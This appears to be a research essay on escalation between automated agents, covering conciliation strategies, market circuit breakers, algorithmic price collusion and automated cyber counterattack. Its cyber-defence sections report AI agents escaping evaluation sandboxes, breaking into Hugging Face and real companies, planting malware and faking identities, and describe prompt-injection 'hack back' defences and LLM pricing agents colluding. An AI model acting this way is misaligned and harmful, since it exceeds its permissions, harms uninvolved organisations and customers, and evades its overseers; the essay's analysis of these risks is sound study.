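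They consider these three cases too few for firm conclusions, but suggest that a unilateral step is more likely to draw a response if it requires a significant sacrifice and is hard to reverse, and if both sides are at similar stages of modernising their forces. They also advise discussing the step privately before announcing it, so that the other side is less likely to dismiss it as propaganda, and then showing publicly that it has been carried out.

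Some of Bidgood and Revill's advice is in tension with GRIT. Osgood wanted the early steps small enough to be safe, and the Belfer Center's account adds that they should be reversible. But a step that risks little and is easy to undo is also easy to offer insincerely. Following Bidgood and Revill's advice makes a step more believable but exposes the side that takes it to a larger loss if the other side doesn't reciprocate. GRIT relies on many small steps to build credibility, which requires patience from owners who may be under attack throughout.

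### What an automated agent would need

GRIT between two automated agents requires a channel that the other side reads. A defensive agent may discard any text from an address it has classed as hostile, and often should, because attackers can hide instructions in messages. The owners would therefore do well to agree, before any conflict starts, on a place and format for announcements. The American and Soviet governments set up their hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed that they needed one.

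The other side must also be able to check each step. If A's agent announces that it will stop blocking B's traffic on a particular route at 14:00, B's agent can send some traffic at 14:01 and see whether it arrives. B couldn't use a similar test to check a promise to delete attack software. A's other programs must respect the announcement too, since B would reasonably see an attack from any of them as a broken promise. Osgood asked for control over de-escalation to be as tight as control over fighting a war, which might be hard for a company that runs dozens of agents.

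Checking one step does not give B a reason to believe the next announcement. A record of kept promises helps, and software can build one quickly. An agent that takes one step every three seconds could carry out 20 announcements in a minute. But 20 low-stakes steps reveal little about what the agent will do when it could gain a lot from a betrayal. Bidgood cites a similar objection from Wheeler, who argues that GRIT has no mechanism to make the parties trustworthy on other issues where the stakes are higher. Taking larger steps only as the other side responds limits the loss from a single betrayal but does not remove the temptation. Slower steps may also be more useful, because they give the human owners time to notice the change and decide whether to let it continue.

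### Tests with language models

No published experiment appears to have compared GRIT with exact matching or a discount between AI agents that were already attacking each other. In the closest test, *ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 12 possible strategy instructions for everyday social scenarios, such as a homeowner asking a relative's partner to move out. One instruction was to announce and carry out a small conciliatory step when talks were deadlocked or tense, invite a response, and cooperate more if one came.

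Conversations associated with the GRIT instruction earned an average reward of 3.90, compared with 3.92 for tit for tat, 3.79 for no strategy and 4.00 for the best instructions. These differences are weak evidence about GRIT itself because a learning program chose the instructions as each conversation developed, so the strategies faced different situations. The scenarios also didn't involve any exchange of attacks.

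Other experiments test communication without a commitment to act. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two models chose in each period whether to attack. War broke out in 65% of games without communication and in 42.5% of games in which the models could send public messages, with 80 games in each condition. But almost all the wars began in the first period, and messages became visible only in later periods, so the drop must have come mostly from the prospect of communication, before either model had read a message from the other. A single attack also ended the game, so the two sides had no chance to de-escalate after one.

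Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open models exchange one-sentence, non-binding messages before each of ten rounds. Across four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the messages cut the rate at which models changed their move from 63.8% to 18.9% and made joint cooperation more common. Much of this effect came from correcting odd behavior in two of the models. Without messages, they switched moves almost every round whatever the incentives, often in step with each other, a pattern that reciprocity would not explain. The result is encouraging for giving agents a communication channel, but it doesn't show that messages can end a feud.

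Asking a model to agree to peace seems to work poorly when it thinks it can win. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between models, players accepted only 3 of 46 ceasefire offers and 1 of 14 peace offers. Peace ended the match in a draw worth 1 point, while a win was worth 3, so refusing it could be sensible. A GRIT step doesn't need the other side's acceptance, but under the same scoring, a player who expected to win would have little reason to reciprocate.

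An owner can also adjust its own agent to escalate less. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), prompting the models to reflect on de-escalation reduced violent escalation in a simulated wargame by over 80%. Making their output less random had a similar effect. Neither change involved announcing a step to the other side.

*Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981) used a design that would transfer easily to agents. Its 48 participants played 30 rounds against a simulated partner that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and always in the last ten. After round 10, the partner sent a note promising to cooperate if the participant did, a note that opened with a plain statement that it would cooperate, or no note. A version for language models could start from an ongoing series of attacks and vary whether the partner announces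 its steps, keeps its word and retaliates when exploited. It should compare this partner with matching and discounting agents that send equally honest messages, because silent ones would leave the same doubt as the 1978 experiment.

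## The case for limits outside the agents: automated trading

Discounted retaliation, exact matching and announced concessions all depend on how the other side's agent responds, which an agent's designer can't control. But whoever runs the platform where the agents interact can limit both of them. Stock exchanges have done this for decades, mainly with circuit breakers, which are rules outside the agents that halt or slow trading when activity crosses a set limit.

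### Two booksellers on Amazon

In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen checked the prices every day until he saw the pattern, which he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

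The loop gain was 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so both prices rose by 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. On the second day Eisen saw bordeebook asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at that gain give $23.7 million, the price's peak on 18 April.

Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen suspects that bordeebook had no copy and was charging enough to buy profnath's and resell it. Profnath's program set its price slightly below bordeebook's each time, as an under-reciprocating agent would. To stop the growth by itself, it would have had to go below 0.787 times bordeebook's price, a discount of more than 21%, and its owner had no reason to know that.

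On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, apparently because somebody had noticed the problem, and bordeebook's price followed, falling to $134.97. The table shows how bordeebook's price would have changed from there under several rules, with one round a day.

| Rule | After 10 days | After 30 days | After 51 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both original multipliers | $1,455 | $169,000 | $24.9 million |
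| No price may rise more than 10% a day | $350 | $2,355 | $17,400 |
| No price may exceed $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Profnath uses a multiplier of 0.75 | $83 | $32 | $12 |
| Profnath averages its usual price with $100 | $173 | $174 | $174 |

The limit on daily rises only slows the growth, which gives someone time to notice it. The cap stops the growth, but at an unreasonable price, and whoever sets it needs some idea of what a book can be worth. A multiplier of 0.75 sends the price towards zero, which is right for reprisals but not for a textbook. Averaging with a fixed price works best here because the price then settles at a sensible level.

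The main argument for putting limits in the venue is that the venue can impose them without knowing how the participants' programs work or needing anyone to change them. Amazon could have imposed either of the first two remedies this way. The other two required a seller to change its own program, and choosing 0.75 also required knowing the competitor's multiplier.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

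A faster feedback loop ran through the US stock market on 6 May 2010. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) quotes at length from the official account by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had traded partly by hand and partly with programs that also factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

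The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade huge numbers of contracts but rarely hold more than three or four thousand. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. In those three minutes they traded nearly 140,000. This rising volume made the fund's program sell faster, although long-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

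A rough calculation shows how the program's selling could keep accelerating. Suppose each contract it sells leads other traders to trade m contracts in the next minute. The program then sells another 0.09m, so its sales grow from minute to minute if m is above about 11. A contract that goes straight to a long-term investor adds little to the volume, but one that short-term traders pass among themselves adds to it every time it changes hands.

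Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, measured this passing, which they call a "hot potato" effect, from the exchange's records of individual trades. In 14 seconds near the bottom of the crash, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while their combined holdings changed by only 200. By then the E-mini had lost 5.1% in 13 minutes, and the waiting orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), the head of the company that runs the exchange, told the US Senate of a final drop of 12.75 index points in about half a second.

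At 2:45:28 a safeguard in the exchange's system paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then reopened with an auction that set a single starting price, as it did each morning. Prices steadied, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

The pause plausibly ended the crash, given the timing, but one event cannot prove it. A pause triggered by an extreme fall will often come near the bottom, and low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. The auction may have mattered as much as the five-second delay. The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling after it recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

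In the 2017 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues report that high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed prices in much the same way during the fall as on the three days before. Testing one of their programs on an ordinary day would therefore probably not have revealed the danger. This is a second argument for placing limits in the exchange, since only the exchange could see what the programs were doing together.

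The fund was hedging shares it owned, and the high-frequency traders were getting rid of contracts they didn't want to hold, so neither was retaliating. (US prosecutors later charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, over deceptive orders that included some placed that day, but the loop in the official account doesn't depend on deceit.) The structure still applies to hostile agents. Each program responds to a quantity that the other programs' responses increase, and the exchange can stop them all before their owners understand what is happening.

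A pause would help two feuding agents less than it helped the market. The market recovered because many investors had their own idea of what the contracts were worth and bought once they had the chance. Two feuding agents have no such third parties, so after a pause they would carry on where they left off. They would need a procedure for restarting, such as clearing both agents' records of unanswered provocations or requiring a person on each side to approve the next reply.

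### Circuit breakers and price bands today

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. According to the SEC, the first version stopped trading for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. These fixed triggers became too strict as the index rose. A 250-point fall was about 12% of the index in 1988 but less than 5% by 1996, when the SEC approved shorter halts. It approved higher triggers a year later. A platform that allowed agents a fixed number of hostile acts a day would have the same problem as its traffic grew.

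The current triggers are percentage falls in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts the whole market for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

Individual shares have narrower limits, which the exchanges adopted in response to the flash crash. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains this system, called limit up-limit down. For shares above $3, the limits are 5% above and below the average price of the past five minutes for large companies, and 10% for most others. A large company's share that has averaged $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the best bid rises to the upper one, traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw it. Otherwise trading in that share stops for five minutes.

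Because the bands follow recent prices, they limit how fast a price can move but not how far it can eventually go, much like the 10% rule in the booksellers' table. Markets need this flexibility, since a company may really have lost half its value. A fixed ceiling has fewer drawbacks for reprisals between agents, because reprisals, unlike prices, don't need to settle at a new level.

In 2025 the system recorded 97,195 of these 15-second states, and only 10,763 of them, or 11%, led to a five-minute pause. A very short first stage may prevent most of the longer pauses, although the count doesn't establish how many episodes would have ended as quickly without any rule. The LULD Plan Operating Committee concludes that the bands need no adjustment, but it isn't independent, because its members are mostly the exchanges that run the system.

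MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026) reports that Nasdaq and NYSE Arca are due to begin overnight trading on 6 December 2026. In August, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved separate price bands for those hours. For most shares, the bands are 20% wide on each side and stay fixed through the night. If an exchange halts a share overnight, trading cannot resume before 4 a.m. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out the proposal, in which the exchanges accept that the bands may stop some prices from reflecting news. They consider this worth it for protection against stray trades when few people are trading. A similar choice arises for agents that run at night, because a five-minute pause does little good if nobody is awake to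 use it.

### Trading that speeds up before a halt

The prospect of a halt gives investors a reason to trade before it comes. An investor who plans to sell and sees the market down 6% may sell at once to avoid getting stuck, and such sales bring the 7% trigger closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a mathematical model in which a circuit breaker tends to lower prices and make them more volatile, which raises the chance of reaching the trigger.

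China's experience in January 2016 fits this. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The breaker took effect on 4 January and closed the market early that day. On 7 January the index fell 5% within the first 15 minutes, and when trading resumed it reached 7% in a minute or two. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day, saying that it had done more harm than good, and mentioned a magnet effect. But investors also had other reasons to sell, as the currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

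The American circuit breaker did better in March 2020, when the pandemic set off the 7% halt on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms judged that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. None of the four days reached the 13% trigger, though the index closed 12% down on 16 March. The spacing of the triggers may explain part of the difference from China. After the first halt, the American index could fall another six percentage points before the next one, while the Chinese index could fall only two before trading ended for the day.

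Agents in conflict could have an even stronger incentive than traders to act before a limit takes effect. If a platform stops all reprisals for a day once they total 500 units, the agent that strikes just before the limit lands a blow that nobody can answer while the stop lasts. A designer could reduce this incentive by gradually shrinking the replies each agent may send as the total rises, so that an agent would gain very little by striking last.

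### Pricing programs that punish price cuts

In the cases so far, the feuding agents have been the main victims, but when sellers undercut each other, their customers benefit. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program could see the previous round's prices and learned by trial and error which price to charge next. Nobody told the programs to collude and they could not communicate, yet they learned to keep prices well above the competitive level.

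To find out how the high prices lasted, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both returned to their high prices over the next several rounds. The punishment usually made the original cut unprofitable. The programs had learned to retaliate and then let the retaliation fade, which is what a damping rule is supposed to achieve, though no designer intended it.

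Softer retaliation between sellers can help them at their customers' expense. Suppose two shops charge $2 for something that would cost $1.60 under competition, and one of them cuts its price by 40 cents by mistake. If each shop exactly matches the other's last cut, one shop is always selling at $1.60. With a multiplier of 0.5, each cut is half the one before, so after six replies the discount is less than a cent and customers are again paying about $2.

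These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, so the result seemed remote from real shops. Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave pricing decisions to agents built on GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, partly because they avoided moves that could start a price war. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. An instruction to avoid escalation might be sensible for an agent that guards a network, but it could keep prices high if a company gave it to a pricing agent.

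Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues examined German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how the stations set prices, so the comparison is less reliable than a simulation. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the programs had learned restraint toward each other.

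A marketplace operator may then need to encourage price cuts instead of damping the response to them, because limiting how fast prices could fall would protect the sellers' arrangement. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) tests rules that show customers more of the sellers who lower their prices. In theory and in simulations with learning programs, such rules could benefit both customers and the platform, though the simulations suggest that the platform may have to consider sellers' past prices and treat sellers unequally.

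### Limits on platforms for AI agents

Several researchers have proposed similar controls for interactions between AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) includes circuit breakers among its proposed safeguards for markets of agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests separate channels for agents' traffic, so that an operator could act on the agents without interrupting everyone else. It also proposes ways to undo what agents have done. Undoing an action goes further than halting the agents, because it can remove the accident that started a series of reprisals. US exchanges did something like this after the flash crash, when they cancelled the trades furthest from earlier prices. Stolen data or a day of lost business is harder to undo.

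Both papers argue for these designs without testing them on agents in conflict. The closest experiment is Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's, on a 5G network, where a fixed limit on the total accounted for nearly all of the arbiter's refusals. This is weak support for capping what agents may do before restricting how often they may do it.

Kirilenko and colleagues argue against controlling fast traders through limits, taxes or fees, because the cost would fall on other people in the market. They prefer to pause trading briefly when buying and selling are badly out of balance, then reopen it in an orderly way. On an agent platform, a strict limit on message rates would similarly slow harmless business every day to prevent a rare conflict. An owner could also evade it easily by running a hundred agents instead of one, unless the platform counted them together.

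An operator must also decide what to measure. A stock exchange has prices, which everyone can see and which mean roughly the same thing to all traders. A platform for agents might count blocked requests, cancelled orders or money lost, but each of these can mislead. For example, the fund's program on 6 May 2010 used trading volume as its guide, and volume was highest when hardly any buyers were left.

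If a platform suspends both parties once an exchange grows large enough, a hostile agent could also trigger the breaker on purpose, just when its victim most needs to act. Suspending only the agent that started the trouble would avoid this, but the operator would have to decide who started it from records that may disagree. It seems safer to halt only hostile acts and still allow backups, repairs and passive filtering, because the victim then loses only its ability to strike back.

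These limits require an operator with power over both sides. Amazon had that power over its booksellers, and the exchange had it over everyone who traded E-minis. A cloud provider might have it over two customers' agents. Companies defending their networks against strangers on the open internet usually have no such operator.

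## The case against automating the counterattack: cyber defence

Even where no operator controls both sides, an owner can limit what its own agent is able to do. On one view, a defensive agent should contain attacks and report them, but never counterattack by itself. Containment stops an attack without harming anyone else, for example by dropping hostile traffic, disconnecting an infected server or cancelling stolen passwords. A counterattack does damage outside the defender's own network, for example by breaking into the machine that an attack seems to come from.

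An agent that only contains attacks has a response multiplier of 0, so the loop gain is 0 however aggressive the other side is. Its designer doesn't have to estimate the opponent's multiplier or correct for a biased sensor. But the agent deters attackers less, because it doesn't punish them for trying. Supporters of this view leave punishment to courts, the police or a counterattack that a person has approved.

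### When containment harms the wrong party

Suppose company A's agent blocks any address that sends it hostile traffic. On some kinds of connection, a sender can give a false return address, as on an envelope. An attacker who gives company B's address can trick A's agent into blocking B. If B sells its products through A's service, it loses business, and its own agent may treat the loss as a provocation. The multiplier is therefore 0 only if the block harms no one else.

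Still, a mistaken block is usually less harmful than a mistaken counterattack. B loses only its access to A, and A can restore that by lifting the block. A designer can also make blocks expire. If A's agent checks again after ten minutes, one forged attack cuts B off for ten minutes rather than until somebody notices the mistake.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial language models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines.

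### How attribution errors start new conflicts

Attribution means working out who is behind an attack. Suppose a company's agent faces 1,000 attacks a year, answers every one, and attributes 90% of them correctly. It then hits 100 innocent parties, and if each of them retaliates, the agent has started 100 new conflicts.

The innocent parties can also hit the wrong target when they reply. If they too are right 90% of the time, ten of their 100 replies hit other outsiders, and one of those ten outsiders' replies hits yet another. That makes about 111 wronged parties, even if the company answers none of the replies. In a longer feud, every further reply carries the same 10% risk, so after seven replies the chance that at least one has hit an outsider is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

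Weaker replies would do less damage to each innocent party, but they would not reduce the number hit. A confidence threshold does reduce that number, because the agent strikes back only when it is sure enough who attacked. Suppose the agent is 98% confident about 500 of the attacks, 90% confident about 300 and 70% confident about 200, and that these confidence levels are accurate.

| Confidence needed to counterattack | True attackers hit | Innocent parties hit | Attacks left unanswered |
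|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| 90% | 760 | 40 | 200 |
| 98% | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Never counterattack | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The 98% threshold prevents nine in ten of the new conflicts but leaves half the attacks unanswered. It may still be too loose for software, because an agent that faced 1,000 attacks a day would start ten new conflicts daily.

The table also depends on the agent judging its own confidence correctly. If it is right only 90% of the time when it reports 98%, the strictest threshold lets through 50 wrongful strikes instead of 10. Deliberate framing is worse, because someone who wants two companies to fight will forge the most convincing evidence possible. A threshold screens out weak evidence, so it won't stop a good forgery. An article in War on the Rocks argues more broadly that defenders can seldom identify an attacker quickly and confidently enough to support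 retaliation.

### Plans for striking back

In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a programme called MonsterMind that would watch for the start of a foreign cyberattack and block it automatically. Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'* quotes the original report as saying that software had done this for decades. The new feature was retaliation without human involvement. Snowden objected that attackers often route their attacks through computers in innocent countries.

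It is unclear how far the programme got. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* describes a plan, while PBS describes a programme the government ran, and both rely on Snowden's account. PBS also reports Snowden's claim that NSA hackers shut down Syria's internet by mistake in 2012. If the claim is true, an automatic Syrian counterattack would have responded to an accident as if it were an act of war.

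Other proposals would let private companies strike back, known as hacking back. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2017 and again in 2019, would have protected some companies from prosecution for leaving their own networks to identify an attacker or disrupt an attack. They would have had to notify the FBI first, and could not have destroyed other people's data. Congress did not pass the bill. The duty to notify suits a company whose staff decide whether to strike back, but it would accomplish little if an AI agent sent the notice and struck a second later.

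A third approach is to plant text that an attacking language model will read and mistake for instructions. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) describe such a defence in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*. It can keep the attacker busy in a decoy, which is containment, or turn it against the machine it is working from, which is counterattack. The defence worked in over 95% of their tests. The defender doesn't need to know who the attacker is, but the counterattack may hit a machine that belongs to someone else.

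### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what an automatic counterattack might have hit. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems, with their usual safeguards reduced (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped a sealed test environment and looked for the test's solutions, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers and copied private data. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) states that no human directed the attack.

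The agents worked partly through other people's systems. A customer of the cloud company Modal had left open a service that let anyone run code on it, according to Modal's technology chief (quoted in Willison, 2026). One agent took over that customer's container, an isolated space for running programs, and used it to launch part of the attack. OpenAI found that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services. They also passed commands to the captured servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. A program that struck back at the nearest visible source could therefore have damaged Modal's customer, a stranger's account or Hugging Face's own platform.

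Even with OpenAI's help, it took time to work out what part third parties had played. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face revised its account in late July to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal's own infrastructure. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a further correction on 30 July, which cleared the people who maintain the test the models had been taking. An unknown third party had set up the outside program that the agents used.

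Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement, all without knowing which model had attacked it. When OpenAI told Hugging Face about stolen credentials on 20 July, the company had already replaced two of them. This is good evidence that containment can work against an unidentified attacker, though here containment came late. The agents had taken less than 13 hours to get from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

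OpenAI did not know what its agents had done either. Its staff did not connect them with the break-in until 20 July, nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers. If Hugging Face's software had struck back during that time, the attack would have looked unprovoked to OpenAI, which would have had no reason to accept the reprisal or explain the mistake.

### Attackers that think they are in a simulation

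After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one test, the made-up target company had the same name as a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

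The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. No policy on counterattacks would have helped them, since an agent can't respond to an attack it hasn't detected.

Retaliation probably would not have deterred the models either, because a model that believes it is in an exercise can mistake a reprisal for part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. When automated scanners installed the package, the model mistook them for scripted characters. It misunderstood the whole situation, so a stronger reply might not have corrected the error.

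A defensive agent could send any suspected AI attacker a message that identifies the system and its owner. This might sometimes work better than a counterattack, and it harms nobody if the suspicion is wrong. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped by itself once it concluded that the company was real. The message shouldn't replace a block, however, because Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was real and carried on in all four runs.

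More cases followed in August. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one agent that faked identities to plant malware and another that broke into a real website. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. None of these accounts describes a victim whose software struck back automatically, so the danger of two agents retaliating against each other remains a prediction.

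### The argument from speed

The best argument for automating the counterattack is that people are too slow to approve a separate response to each of an attacker's actions. Hugging Face's log of the attack had more than 17,000 entries, and the program that controlled the captured servers checked for new commands every five seconds.

People can also make the wrong decision. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, before the break-in. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents carried on until their traffic brought down an internal service on 4 July. An automatic rule that paused the test at the first alert would have done better.

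But both examples support automatic containment more than automatic counterattack. A defender has to block an intruder within seconds, but punishment can usually wait. The difficult case is an attack that the defender can't block, such as a flood of traffic that fills its connection before any filter can act. Striking the source might then be the only quick way to stop the damage.

Suppose such an attack does 10 units of damage an hour, and a person needs two hours to confirm the attacker's identity. An automatic strike that hits the right target 90% of the time, and ends the attack when it does, prevents 18 units of damage on average. The strike is worthwhile if hitting the wrong target, including the conflict that follows, would do less than 180 units of damage. If containment first cuts the damage to 1 unit an hour, the strike prevents only 1.8 units on average, and the threshold falls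 to 18. Better containment therefore weakens the case for an automatic strike. Two hours is optimistic, given how long attribution took in July.

Asking a hosting company to shut down the relay may be quicker and harm nobody. Relays on the open internet often run on such a company's machines. An agent could report the relay automatically, with its evidence, and leave the company to decide. This works only if hosting companies answer such reports quickly and check them, since an attacker could send false ones.

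### Whether states' restraint would survive automation

Research on cyberattacks between governments gives some reason to think these fears are exaggerated. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) notes that studies using records of real events, surveys and simulations have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. One common explanation is that most cyberattacks do too little damage to make a crisis worse.

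The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), by Jensen and Valeriano, reports a survey of 1,000 adults in each of three countries: the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised one of two fictional nuclear-armed rivals in a crisis. The researchers varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose a cyber response. They conclude that cyber operations give states a way to respond without military force. In June 2019, for instance, after Iran shot down an American drone, the United States responded with a limited cyber operation instead of an air strike.

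This evidence is reassuring about war, but less so about feuds between agents. A government that chooses a cyberattack over an air strike has still retaliated. Two companies' agents could exchange cyberattacks for months without either side turning to anything worse, and researchers looking only for military escalation would count that as restraint.

People also judge cyberattacks by more than the harm they do. *Responding to Uncertainty* reports that Kreps and Schneider found in 2019 that the public is less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Schneider (2018) outlines a survey of Americans with nine scenarios of an attack on a US power plant, which varied both the weapon and the result, such as economic damage or loss of life. An agent that measures only lost money or hours of interruption would ignore the type of weapon, so it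 could match the harm of a cyberattack exactly and still retaliate more than the people it defends would want.

The evidence also has gaps. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) points out that no two nuclear-armed peers have yet used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber conflict can relieve pressure in some circumstances and invite war in others, so the lack of escalation in peacetime may not predict what happens in a crisis.

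It is hard to establish how much of the restraint depended on slow human decisions, because people made the decisions in nearly all the cases that researchers have studied. Automation would weaken some of the reasons for restraint more than others. If cyberattacks rarely escalate because they do little damage, the same should be true when software launches them, provided their number stays small. But if leaders stay calm because they can keep an attack secret, wait for better evidence or decide to ignore it, an automatic counterattack takes those choices away. It would also happen before public reluctance could restrain it.

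Evidence from outside cyber conflict suggests that time does matter. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that no Cold War proxy conflict grew into a great-power war partly because decision-makers had hours to respond. They also credit direct communication and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines, and they expect AI to shorten the time available. This is a qualitative judgement about proxy wars, so it can't settle how much delay contributed to restraint in cyberspace.

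The loss of time could matter most in cases of spying. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* warns that a state could mistake espionage for preparation for an attack, and strike first. The two can look identical from inside the network. A person who finds such an intruder can watch it for a week, ask allies what they have seen, or telephone the other government, but an agent ordered to counterattack on detection would do so before anyone could take these steps.

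## Whether language models over-retaliate in simulated crises

An agent ordered to counterattack on detection has no choice, but an agent built on a language model may have to decide how hard to hit back. Most of the evidence on how models make this decision comes from simulated crises in which they play the leaders of rival states. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of 21 simulated crises. But King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, a press release about the same research, said that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of them.

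Neither figure shows whether models over-retaliate, meaning that their response multiplier is above 1. A model could often strike first and still return less than it received in every later exchange. Another might never strike first but match every blow, so that one accident would keep it fighting indefinitely. Whether a model starts conflicts, whether it returns more than it received and whether it ever steps down are therefore separate questions, and most studies address only the first.

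### Whether models start conflicts

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a language model play eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. They tested five models, all now several generations old, and most escalated even when the scenario began without a conflict. The scores measured how severe each country's actions were but did not compare each action with the one it answered, so the results show that hostility grew but not whether over-retaliation caused it.

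Some of the growth could also have come from the narrator, a separate model that summarised the consequences of each day's actions. The countries had that summary when they planned their next moves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists escalation through such adjudication among the ways wargames with language models can fail, and argues that no such wargame should inform policy without an auditable safety case.

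Comparisons with people have given mixed results. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) found in *Human vs. Machine* that models and national security experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions in a crisis between the United States and China. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just to give a decision. NSI's *Artificial Instinct* reports that in a simulated conflict over Taiwan, people kept escalating while the AI played defensively.

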